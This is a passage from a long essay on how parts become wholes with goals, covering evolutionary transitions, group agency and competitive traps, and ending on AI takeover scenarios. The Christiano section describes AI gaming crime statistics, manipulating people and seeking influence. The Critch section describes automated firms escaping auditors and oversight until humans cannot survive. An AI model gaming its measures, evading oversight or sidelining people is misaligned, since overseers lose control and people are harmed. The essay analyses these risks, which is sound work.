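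These cases show that people can refuse a technology, but they don't refute the weaker claim that refusal has limits. Austrians gave up only one way of making electricity, and a coal-fired station later went up a few kilometres from Zwentendorf. The vote was also possible because Austria could do without the plant, whereas it could not easily have voted to close every power station in the country.

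Jedlička describes the military historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Roland adds that people also open the door, because they make the inventions. The metaphor suits the Austrian vote, in which one decision bound the whole country. It suits the Skolt herders less well, because the first adopters changed conditions for everyone else. Whether people can refuse a technology depends a good deal on whether, and how early, they can decide together.

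In his last chapter, under the heading "Luddism as Epistemology", Winner proposed that people deliberately take technological systems apart, or do without them for a time, to learn what those systems do and which of them they need. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann traces the roots of this idea to twentieth-century modernism. The consultants at BCG later tried a small version of it when they switched off their phones for one evening a week, and they learned that their clients hardly minded. The experiment is easiest where people depend on a system least, and it would be much more dangerous with a city's electricity, because hospitals and water pumps need it every hour.

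## How parts become a whole with goals of its own, 1970–2025

Thomas Hughes's idea of momentum does not explain how a large system could acquire a goal. Evolution has repeatedly produced wholes with goals of their own. An animal's cells, for example, descend from cells that once lived alone, and now they keep the animal alive. From 1970, biologists worked out in some detail how such wholes form. Philosophers later asked when a committee or a company counts as an agent, and computer scientists proposed a formal test. These accounts are more useful than Spencer's or Reiser's comparisons with bodies and brains, because they set conditions that an economy or a firm can fail to meet.

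### From many to one

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described eight changes in how living things store and pass on information. Self-copying molecules came together inside compartments, and separate genes joined into chromosomes. DNA and proteins took over work that RNA had done alone. Simple cells merged into complex ones, and some of these began to reproduce sexually. Later changes produced multicellular bodies, colonies with sterile castes, and human societies with language.

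After many of these changes, units that once reproduced alone could do so only as part of something larger. A liver cell's distant ancestors reproduced on their own, but its own line ends when the body dies. Moynihan thinks Wheeler had already implied that evolution builds more and more complex wholes out of separate parts.

Human societies are on the list because language gave people a new way to pass on information. People can still have children without their nation's help, so being on the list does not make a nation an organism.

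*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes two ways new individuals have formed. In a "fraternal" transition, relatives stay together, as the cells of an animal do after the egg divides. They have similar interests from the start, but the group needs a way to reproduce. In an "egalitarian" transition, unrelated partners join, as two kinds of microbe did to form the first complex cell. These partners have to align their interests as well as pass on their partnership to the next generation.

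### Selection within groups and between them

A cell that spends energy on the common good has less left for its own offspring than a neighbour that contributes nothing. One would expect cooperation to die out in every group. In 1970 George Price, an American chemist who had taken up genetics in London, published an equation that shows how it can spread all the same. For groups that start out the same size, it is:

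w̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(W, P) + E(W × ΔP)

P is the share of cooperators in a group, ΔP is the change in that share over one generation, and W is the average number of offspring per member. On the left, w̄ is the average number of offspring in the whole population, and Δp̄ is the change in the overall share of cooperators. The covariance is positive if groups with a larger share of cooperators tend to have more offspring per member. The last term is the average change within groups, with more weight for groups that have more offspring per member.

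Suppose one group of ten has eight cooperators and another has two. Non-cooperators average 1 offspring plus twice the share of cooperators in their group, and cooperators average 0.2 fewer than non-cooperators in the same group.

| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | |
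| Offspring per non-cooperator | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 19.2 of 24.4 (78.7%) | 2.4 of 13.6 (17.6%) | 21.6 of 38 (56.8%) |

The cooperators' share falls inside both groups, but their overall share rises from 50% to about 57%, because the group with more of them has far more offspring. In the equation, W is 2.44 for the first group and 1.36 for the second, so the covariance is 0.162. The change inside the groups contributes −0.032. The sum is 0.130, and dividing it by the average of 1.9 offspring gives a rise of 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points.

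If the two groups never mix, the overall share of cooperators rises to about 70% in the fifth generation and then falls, because by then nearly everyone belongs to the first group, where cooperation has been declining all along. If everyone mixes after the first generation and splits into two identical groups, the covariance is zero and the share drops from 57% to 54% in one generation. Cooperation can keep spreading only if something keeps producing groups with different shares of cooperators.

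The equation also does not prove that cooperators sacrifice themselves. If one of the eight cooperators in the first group stopped, it would gain 0.2, but lose 0.2 because the group's share of cooperators would fall from 80% to 70%. A cooperator in this group has fewer offspring than its non-cooperating neighbours, but no fewer than it would have if it stopped cooperating. Price's equation divides a change into parts, and biologists who prefer to count benefits to individuals or genes can describe the same change in their own terms.

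### Keeping the peace and breeding as a unit

A lasting transition also requires the group to suppress conflict among its members. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs that become males, but other workers eat most of these eggs, so a worker gains little by laying. In animals that reproduce sexually, most genes have the same one-in-two chance of getting into a given egg or sperm, so a gene usually spreads most by helping the whole body reproduce. In the two-group example, a penalty of 0.2 on non-cooperators would cancel their advantage, and cooperation would no longer decline inside either group.

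The group must also reproduce as a unit and have offspring that resemble it. A honeybee colony does this when the old queen leaves with a swarm of workers and a daughter takes over the nest. A crowd that splits in two does so only if each half inherits whatever made the original crowd distinctive.

Rainey and his colleagues have bred simple groups of this kind from bacteria. In a still tube of broth, some bacteria produce a glue and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Mutants that make no glue save energy but weaken the mat, which collapses if there are too many of them. But these cheats can also swim away, and some of their descendants can make glue again, so they can seed new mats. When the experimenters let mats reproduce through the cheats, selection began to favour the group over its cells. The mats became better at founding new mats, while the individual cells became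 less fit.

An industrial economy has ways to suppress conflict, such as courts and contracts, but the world economy as a whole does not reproduce. Firms, cities and states are better candidates for wholes with goals of their own, because there are many of each and they compete.

### Did farming make people ultrasocial?

Two American economists, Gowdy and Krall (2015), argued in *The economic origins of ultrasociality* that competition between groups changed human life in this way after people took up farming. They call the few species that have a complex division of labour and live almost entirely from agriculture "ultrasocial". These include humans and some insects, such as leafcutter ants, which feed chewed leaves to a fungus and eat what grows.

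On their account, farming gave an advantage to groups that managed food production actively, divided their work more finely and gained from being larger. These groups grew and displaced others. A large population and intensive use of land then became advantages in themselves, which reinforced the process. Individuals lost autonomy to the group. This would explain the old puzzle of why people took up farming even though the skeletons of many early farmers are shorter than those of the hunter-gatherers before them and show more disease and worse teeth. Farming might have spread despite harming individuals because groups that adopted it outcompeted others.

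*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with more than 20 replies, several of which denied that selection between groups was needed. In *Ultrasociality without group selection* (2016), the psychologist Max Krasnow pointed out that natural selection acts on reproduction, and that quality of life matters only to the extent that it affects reproduction. He compared the move to crowded cities with the appetite that leads people to eat Big Macs and have heart attacks. Both may be bad for people, but neither is evidence of selection between groups. He also argued that hunter-gatherers have the same mental abilities for trading, forming alliances and detecting freeloaders, so these abilities are older than farming.

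Sheskin, Lambert and Baumard (2016) thought that individuals gain by living in large societies because they have more choice of partners to cooperate with. Stith and Vigil (2016) also preferred an explanation based on individual self-interest. Another reply cited archaeological evidence that even at Çatalhöyük, a very large early settlement in what is now Turkey, households worked their own small plots and stored most of their food privately. People farming for the good of the group would presumably have shared more of their food.

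These replies weaken the claim about group selection more than the claim about lost autonomy. Suppose a household that plants grain can feed six children, while one that hunts can feed four. Farming families multiply, clear the woods and drive off the game. After some generations, everyone depends on farming, even families that would rather hunt, and they work harder than their ancestors did. Each household acted in its own interest at every step, so competition between households can reduce their autonomy without group selection. Ancient DNA shows that farmers from Anatolia largely replaced the hunter-gatherers of much of Europe, but either group selection or competition between households could explain that.

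Levine (2016), an anthropologist, objected to the comparison with ants because such different animals can arrive at similar solutions without revealing much about each other. He noted that gardening societies in parts of New Guinea and the Amazon have little inequality, so farming alone does not produce a state. He found it convincing that elites had driven the growth of human societies by trying to extend their own control. *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* likewise gives norms, institutions and power as much weight as efficiency in explaining how people divide their work. If elites directed the change, it was more planned than Gowdy and Krall suggest.

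Krall later used a more cautious term, the "economic superorganism". In *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, she says that the term is not biological and that no humans are superorganisms in the way insects are. She still regards farming societies as cohesive wholes that change the individual's standing within the group. Historians could check the remaining claim, that individuals become subordinate to the group, by asking how easily people could leave and what they lost by leaving. Whether such a whole has a goal remains an open question.

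### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) thinks that people are unlikely ever to become like worker ants, but that they could form a new individual together with machines. He argues that this depends on children inheriting the pairing. He imagined a society that gives each child an AI device whose algorithms come from the parents' devices. Families would then differ in their combination of people and software, and natural selection could act on the combination.

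Rainey and Hochberg (2025) broadened the argument in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* by imagining an AI system spread across the world, "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function" (quoted on Bownds's blog, 2025). Competition, as well as design, could produce such a system by favouring whichever one best coordinates people. People and the system would shape each other until the system became "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual" (quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, 2025).

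Like Pawlowski's Leviathan, a single worldwide system would have the weakness of leaving no descendants. Rainey accepts this in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He thinks a system that persists without reproducing could still affect which people have more children, and could even create conditions in which selection acts on people and AI together. But the combination would not reproduce, so it would not be an evolutionary individual in the full sense. It could become one only if AI systems reproduced and evolved as partners of humans, or if people passed AI systems on to their children.

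Price's equation implies that natural selection could act on families together with their AI systems only if families had different systems, the differences affected how many children they raised, and the children kept their parents' version. At present a company can update the same model for millions of users overnight, which removes differences between families. Companies also replace their models many times in the 25 or 30 years it takes a child to grow up. Parents already hand down phones, accounts and settings, as Rainey notes, but these are a poor copy of anything that mattered to the parents' success.

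Rainey's suggestion about business is more plausible, because firms change much faster than families. Firms vary and compete, but he says they do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. AI could change this if a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were all in software that its owners could copy. Someone could install the software in a new place and hire new people to work with it, and the new firm would resemble its parent. Competition would then favour the combinations of software and people that most reliably produced similar firms. Workers would be more likely to keep their jobs the more closely they followed the software's routines.

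Restaurant chains already copy themselves to some extent by using an operations manual. But the head office opens the new branches, and a successful branch does not usually open branches of its own. A firm run by portable software would go further only if its copies could start new firms without going back to the original owner. People would still decide whether to copy the firm, so selection could mainly favor firms that serve their owners.

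Rainey warns that the species that starts such a transition need not end up in charge. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and now supplies energy. Humans could similarly become an essential but subordinate part of something they had begun. The comparison illustrates what might happen but gives no reason to think it likely. Rainey himself considers the result hard to predict, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, in *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, says the outcome depends on how societies govern the integration of AI.

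People might also belong to a larger individual without recognising it. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* raises this problem and mentions a rival theory that treats a closed human group and its culture together as a proto-organism. The theory dates the first of these to more than half a million years ago. Theorists can place the same transition in the distant past, the present or the future, which suggests that the evidence does not yet constrain them much.

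An evolutionary individual would not necessarily have a mind either. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation would make a combination of humans and AI a cognitive individual as well. Philosophers had an answer to a similar question, about groups of people that meet and vote, some years earlier.

### How a group can disagree with its members

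The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit began with a voting problem that legal scholars had noticed among judges. Suppose a chemical plant has a three-person safety committee, which will shut the plant if a certain valve is worn (p) and a worn valve could cause an explosion (q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
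| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A committee of three can contradict itself even when each member's views are consistent. By two votes to one each time, it can hold that a valve is worn, that a worn valve could cause an explosion, and that these claims are not both true. List and Pettit called this the "discursive dilemma".

In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on p, q and "p and q" if it accepts any consistent opinions that members may have, gives all members equal weight, and decides every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

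A committee that wants to be consistent must therefore give something up. One option is to vote only on p and q and derive the conclusion from the results. The committee then shuts the plant, although two of its three members think there is no reason to. With three conditions, it can even adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. This happens when each member rejects a different condition, because each condition still passes by two votes to one.

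In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argued that a group organised in this way can be an agent. It needs judgements about the world, aims, and the ability to act on both reasonably consistently. The members' opinions and the rules they follow determine everything the group thinks, but one can't learn the group's view of a proposition just by asking each member about it. Past decisions can also constrain the group. A committee that accepted p in January and q in March may have to accept "p and q" in June, even if most of its members have never accepted both.

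This explains precisely, and without mystery, how people can carry out a policy that none of them favours. But the members can usually see what is happening and change the rules. They can also cheat. If Member 2 wants to keep the plant open, she can vote against p even though she believes it, and the committee will then reject p. The group's consistency depends on members honestly reporting what they think about each condition instead of voting for the result they want.

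Most group agents are designed, so they fail the condition of being unintended. A market isn't a group agent, because nothing in it collects the traders' judgements and makes them consistent. One trader may be buying wheat for the same reason that another is selling it. A company with a board, a budget and a record of past decisions comes much closer to being a group agent, which is one reason later writers have compared corporations to artificial agents.

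### A test for agents

List and Pettit's account is based on how a group is organised. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), a team of AI researchers mostly at DeepMind, proposed a test based only on how a system responds. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

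They illustrate the test with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, against 30% if it tries to go left. If the experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this from repeated trials, a mouse that is an agent will switch to choosing left.

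The test can also distinguish the things an agent wants for their own sake from the things it wants only as a means. A mouse that has learned how slippery the ice is will adjust to it. If the experimenter then arranges for the cheese to arrive regardless of where the mouse is standing, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting, because it cared about its position only as a way to get fed.

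This standard is stricter than goal-directedness. An ordinary thermostat is goal-directed, but if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with its designers, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler.

A firm can pass this test. Suppose a bakery makes loaves for £1 each and can sell 100 a day at £3 or 130 at £2.50. It charges £3, because that earns £200 a day after costs and £2.50 would earn £195. If a rival opens nearby and only 70 people will now pay £3, the bakery would earn £140 at that price but still £195 at £2.50, so it cuts the price. It would adapt in the same way to many other changes in how its prices affect sales.

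It is less clear whether the agent is the bakery or its manager. One test is to pay the manager a fixed salary and see whether prices still respond. If they stop responding, the manager had been working for a bonus. But if the owners then replace the manager and prices respond again, the larger system of owners, managers and pay adapts even when no individual manager cares about profit. Such a firm has a goal in a fairly strong sense, though its owners usually chose that goal.

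A market for bread does worse, because the price does not rise in order to bring in more bread. When more people want bread, the price rises and bakers make more. But if the government fixed the supply with a quota, more buyers would still push the price up by outbidding one another, even though the higher price could no longer increase the supply. Similarly, in cities that severely restrict building, rising demand can push rents up for years without bringing many new homes. The buyers and sellers are agents, and so is a government that lifts the quota when prices get too high, but the market itself is not, at least with respect to supply.

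But the result depends on how the investigator describes the system. Kenton and colleagues divide the variables into ordinary ones and "mechanisms", which set the rules by which the ordinary ones behave. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that they never define what makes a variable a mechanism. An investigator can draw essentially the same model with or without mechanisms, and the procedure will find an agent only in the version that has them. The procedure is also theoretical, and the proof that it works assumes that agents always respond in the best possible way, which neither bakeries nor mice do. Someone who already believed that the economy was an agent might be able to draw a diagram in which it passed. The test is therefore more useful for making people say what they would expect to see if they were right than for establishing whether they are.

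### Elster's missing mechanism

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster had made a related demand of sociologists and Marxists around 1980. They often explained a practice by its benefit to some group or system. Elster objected that such an explanation holds only if the practice does benefit the group, nobody intended the benefit or recognised that the practice caused it, and the benefit sustains the practice through a feedback loop that passes through the group. He thought that many authors established the benefit but assumed the feedback loop without demonstrating it.

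One of his examples came from Marx, who had observed that when able people without money can become capitalists, their rise strengthens the rule of capital because it brings in the best minds of the lower classes. That may well be true, but their rise can be explained without it. Ambitious people want to get rich, and banks lend to those who look likely to repay, whether or not capital as a whole benefits.

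The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that people can know that a feature's benefit explains it before they know how. Long before Darwin described natural selection, naturalists had good reason to think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Elster answered that without a mechanism, one cannot rule out coincidence or a third factor that produces both the practice and the benefit. Cohen's example also favours his case, because almost every part of a bird seems to suit its way of life. Economies contain a great deal that benefits nobody, so the fact that an economic practice is beneficial is weaker evidence that the benefit explains it.

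By Elster's standard, natural selection provides a mechanism for Wheeler's ants, because colonies that maintain themselves leave more colonies. Smith gave a mechanism for the natural price, Marx for accumulation, and Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor for long hours in law firms. In these three cases, people who act otherwise lose money, customers or promotion. The electricity company that advertised to fill its power stations also has a feedback loop, but its managers understood and wanted the result, so their intentions are enough to explain it.

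Ellul only partly explained how parts become a whole with goals of its own. He described the pressure on officials to choose whatever scores best, but he did not show that their choices sustain technique as a whole. Pawlowski, Patten and Reiser offered no mechanism. Gowdy and Krall proposed competition between groups, which is a real mechanism, but their critics have a simpler one that fits the same evidence. Rainey's mechanism would work if firms or families could pass on their AI systems, which so far they hardly do.

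Most mechanisms people have proposed for economies are forms of competition, and Elster doubted that competition between firms is usually fast enough to do what natural selection does. If a bad practice makes a firm shrink by 1% a year relative to its rivals, the firm takes about 70 years to fall to half its relative size. Technology, laws and tastes will have changed many times by then, and the practice may have become an advantage. Selection is a more convincing explanation where the penalty is large and quick, as when a firm that refuses to match a rival's price loses most of its customers within months.

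## Competition without a planner, 1994–2023

Elster's doubts concern bad practices that ruin a firm slowly. But managers who expect a loss may change a practice long before it ruins the firm, so competition can also work through expectations. From the 1990s, several writers argued that such competition could cause a whole economy to stop serving human purposes, and that automation would remove much of what holds it back.

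### A trap for two firms

Suppose two insurers use software to decide claims, and each pays staff to review the software's decisions. Either could drop the review, cut its prices and take customers from the other. The table gives illustrative figures for their yearly earnings, in millions of pounds.

| | Second firm keeps review | Second firm drops review |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps review | 10 each | First 6, second 12 |
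| First firm drops review | First 12, second 6 | 8 each |

If the second firm keeps its review, the first earns 12 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it. If the second firm drops its review, the first earns 8 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping it. Either way, the first firm earns 2 more by dropping the review. The second firm faces the same choice, so both drop the review and earn 8, instead of the 10 each would have earned if both had kept it. A promise to keep the review would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

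A penalty of 3 for dropping the review reverses this. If its rival keeps the review, a firm now earns 9 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If its rival drops the review, the firm earns 5 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it. Both firms therefore keep the review, and neither pays the penalty. But if inspectors catch only half the offenders, an offender loses 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2 it gains, so both firms drop the review again.

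Two firms that compete year after year might manage without a regulator. Suppose each keeps its review until the other drops it, and then drops its own for good. A firm that drops its review first gains 2 that year and loses 2 in every later year, so it has no reason to do so if the firms expect to compete for more than one further year. This would be harder with a hundred firms, because each could hope to drop its review unnoticed.

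Everything depends on the numbers, and people can get them wrong, as BCG's consultants did about their clients.

### Land welcomes the runaway

Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, did not want anyone to stop the process. RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) dates his talk *Meltdown* to the spring of 1994. The talk begins with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity", in which trade and technology speed each other up until machines improve themselves and social order crumbles. In Land's account, markets "learn to manufacture intelligence" while politics "tries to get a grip". D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* quotes his best-known prediction, also from 1994: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

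Marx had described value that expands for its own sake and hoped workers would end this expansion, but Land thought capitalism had no external limit and welcomed that. According to an essay in the art journal e-flux, Land saw capitalism as the ultimate agent of history, and politics and morality as obstacles to it. People might eventually be discarded as "mere drag" on the planetary intelligence that capitalism was building. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), Land described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from its enemy's resources.

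Land describes a runaway process driven by amplifying feedback, which does not steer towards anything by itself. His image of an invasion from the future gives the process a destination, but a machine that does not yet exist cannot steer it there. Land also gave people no reason to welcome the outcome. He did not judge history by human welfare, though most of his readers presumably do.

### Alexander's Moloch

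Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, feared much the same process. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), he named competitive traps after Moloch, an ancient god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". He asked who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*, he says that nobody literally blames a Carthaginian demon, and that imagining the system as an agent shows how far it is from being one.

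His most extreme example is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. Everyone, including the leaders, hates the rules but obeys because they expect the others to enforce them. Pawlowski's Leviathan had no such penalty. The country's trap is easier to escape than the insurers'. If all the citizens believed that enforcement would stop tomorrow, they could safely stop obeying, whereas an insurer gains by dropping its review even when it trusts its rival to keep one.

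Another of his examples, closer to ordinary business, is a lake shared by a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1, so none of them earns anything. If they all run filters that cost $300 a month, each earns $700. An owner who then switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so he earns $999, and every other owner has the same incentive to do so.

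Nintil's *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95% selfish. The fish farm example suggests otherwise, at least if being 95% selfish means that an owner gives other people's losses a twentieth of the weight of his own. An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farms $999 in total. He would count their loss as about $50, so he would still switch it off. Such slight unselfishness is enough only where the harm to others is more than 20 times the gain, as it would be if the waste also poisoned a town's drinking water. Many of the worst harms are of this kind.

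Alexander also gave four reasons why life is not already much worse: people still have resources to spare, bodies can take only so much exploitation, firms have to satisfy customers and workers, and people can coordinate through governments, laws and customs. The owners of a coffee plantation in Ethiopia may want to cut every cost, but if the coffee is bad Americans won't buy it, and if the wages are too low nobody will pick it. The need to satisfy customers and workers stops protecting them when the owners find a pesticide that makes customers ill without their knowing why, or a robot that picks more cheaply than people.

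He expected technology to weaken the first three restraints, leaving coordination as the main one. Since governments can also fall into traps, he hoped that people would build a superintelligent AI that shared human values and let it take charge. That would replace an undesigned ruler with a designed one. Russell's objection to a world brain also applies to this AI, because citizens could not vote it out of office.

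### An economy without customers

Alexander returned to the subject in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on Slate Star Codex. He called it "inspired" by Land, though he was unsure whether he had understood Land. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to help humanity, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. Eventually, a mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice.

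One algorithm then replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and another algorithm replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials for other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing by every usual measure without serving anyone.

Alexander saw the obvious objection that every chain of customers should lead back to somebody who wants something, since the first companies had to sell to people and later ones sold to companies that sold to people. Chains of ownership should lead back to people too. He could think of two ways the link to people could break by accident.

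The first is a closed loop in which a mining company buys only robots and sells only steel, while a robot company buys only steel and sells only mining robots. If a robot takes one tonne of steel to build and digs enough ore for five tonnes before it wears out, the two companies can grow fivefold with each generation of robots, whether or not anyone else wants steel. But they would also need ore, land and electricity. If people own these and charge for them, the companies would have to sell something outside the loop to pay. The loop escapes human control only if the companies own everything they need or can take it.

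The second is a long chain of companies whose aims each differ slightly from their customers', so that the difference is large after a hundred steps. Alexander mentioned a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit price differences a moment sooner, and wondered whose needs this served. But money flows back along the chain, so the differences do not simply add up. If nobody buys a company's cars, the battery maker cancels its orders from the mine, and the mine closes. The danger is greatest where companies can profit from one another without pleasing any final customer.

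A reader of Slate Star Codex replied that an economy can change only as fast as people put AI in charge of it, and that the owners of the first AI systems would remain very rich customers. Alexander himself did not expect a whole economy of automated companies, because he thought a superintelligent AI would emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build one.

### Corporations as artificial agents

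Others thought such agents already existed. The British science fiction writer Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017 that corporations are old, slow AIs. He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal.

In *Emergences* (2019), the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis also argued that corporations and states have developed goals that differ from those of their founders, owners, workers and customers. He argued that information technology strengthened them by holding larger organisations together, and that it also took away employees' discretion. An employee could once quietly ignore a senseless or unkind policy, but today her computer may not let her. His example of an unplanned result was Facebook, whose business model helped conspiracy theorists organise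 although nobody at the company had decided that it should.

Hillis believed that no individual could control such bodies. He relied on a law named after the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In Hillis's version, a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. This proves less than he suggested. A thermostat has only two states, on and off, but can control the temperature of a room full of countless moving molecules because it responds only to temperature. Similarly, a chief executive cannot direct every decision in a large company, but she can close a factory, and a government can ban a product.

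When Hillis presented these ideas to a group of scholars, the psychologist Alison Gopnik replied that people had become healthier and safer since modern states and corporations appeared. She saw no reason in principle why a corporation's goals must conflict with those of individuals. Hillis agreed that people are not powerless, but thought that technology was strengthening large organisations more than individuals. The political scientist Robert Axelrod added that a small restaurant tries to make money and survive, whereas a huge chain can also try to shape the regulations it works under.

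In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) accepted that the bargain had been beneficial so far. In his view, modern states and corporations helped to more than double life expectancy and ended centuries of economic stagnation, a change he calls "the First Singularity". They differ from ancient Rome in that people can copy them. Denmark and South Korea have little else in common, yet both prosper with the same basic kind of state. Runciman thinks such organisations resemble robots because they keep working when their staff change.

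Past benefits are less reassuring if they depended on states and firms needing people. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and teach them to read. According to Engelsberg Ideas, Runciman suggests that people may lose their usefulness, as horses did within a few decades of the internal combustion engine. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike horses, can vote and own shares, which they might use to protect themselves.

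Corporations, like most group agents, are designed, so the unplanned part is more likely to lie in the competition between them.

### Christiano on what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, explained how automation could widen the gap between what organisations pursue and what people want. The first half of the essay describes a gradual failure that begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Christiano rejected the familiar picture of one malicious machine suddenly overpowering humanity.

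A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the one that works best. Nobody can use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so it improves persuasion much faster than it improves helping people make such decisions.

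A hypothetical city's police force shows how this could go wrong. The city has 1,000 crimes a year, and victims report 600 of them. Better patrols would prevent 50 crimes and cut reports to 570. A longer reporting form would prevent none, but so many victims would give up that reports would fall to 500. Software built to minimize reported crime will select the form. The city can add a survey of victims, but the software could then score better by finding whatever makes people give reassuring answers.

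Christiano thought that people would keep up with such problems for a while by improving the measures and banning the worst tricks. As systems became more complex, people would have to automate this repair work too, and the automation would again be optimized for something easy to measure. Companies would increasingly make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Legislators would appear to solve problems while citizens could no longer tell whether they had. Some states might stop the process at home, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

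Christiano's argument is a more exact version of the complaint that Ellul's followers make about officials who prefer whatever is easy to count. Its weak point is assuming that checking will fall behind. The same technology could make some checks easier, for example by reading every complaint that a police force turned away. The argument holds only if AI becomes better at influencing measurements than at explaining honestly what lies behind them. In the second half of the essay, Christiano adds the separate danger of AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

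He also argued that people could not easily change their minds later. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, he compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees who do almost all the world's work. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems together would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to go back.

### Critch's production web

Christiano's essay describes the symptoms of the failure in many institutions. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, focused on the process that might drive it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) uses the term RAAP for a process that tends to reach the same outcome whoever carries out the steps. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and he catches up.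 The leader may change several times. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade him alone.

His main example, the "production web", begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers find that it can also direct their staff, including in personal disputes, so it takes over many of the managers' jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind, which up to this point makes the example an ordinary competitive trap.

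In the next stage, the most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and factories that can make almost anything, so together they can operate without buying from anyone else. One of them adapts the management software to do engineering, including improving the software itself. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

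Governments then lose track of the companies. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies and leave no paper trail an auditor can follow. The companies still sell excellent goods at very low prices. This protects them in court, because American competition cases depend mostly on whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers appear to be doing well. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content.

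By the time people agree that the companies' aims threaten them, they cannot stop production, because the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits people. Production gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until nobody can survive.

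Critch then gives other versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves, and countries with loose rules grow so fast that stricter countries relax theirs or become irrelevant. Every version ends the same way, which he attributes to competitive pressure, described as a control loop that favours faster production. He counts competition that lowers AI companies' safety standards as a process of the same kind.

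This is a better case for goal-directedness than Pawlowski or Land had, because it predicts what will happen when someone interferes. If one company stops automating, its customers should move to a rival, and total automation should soon return to its old path. But the production web would have a goal only as long as people failed to act together. If every company slowed down under an enforceable rule, there would be no rival to take their customers, and in Critch's account only newcomers or governments that broke ranks would restore the old pace.

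Critch proposed two kinds of remedy and thought both were probably needed. One is to make sure each AI system strongly opposes pushing people aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he admitted researchers still had to work out what that level was. Jan Kulveit and colleagues later extended the argument from the economy to culture and the state.

### Can people stop the companies?

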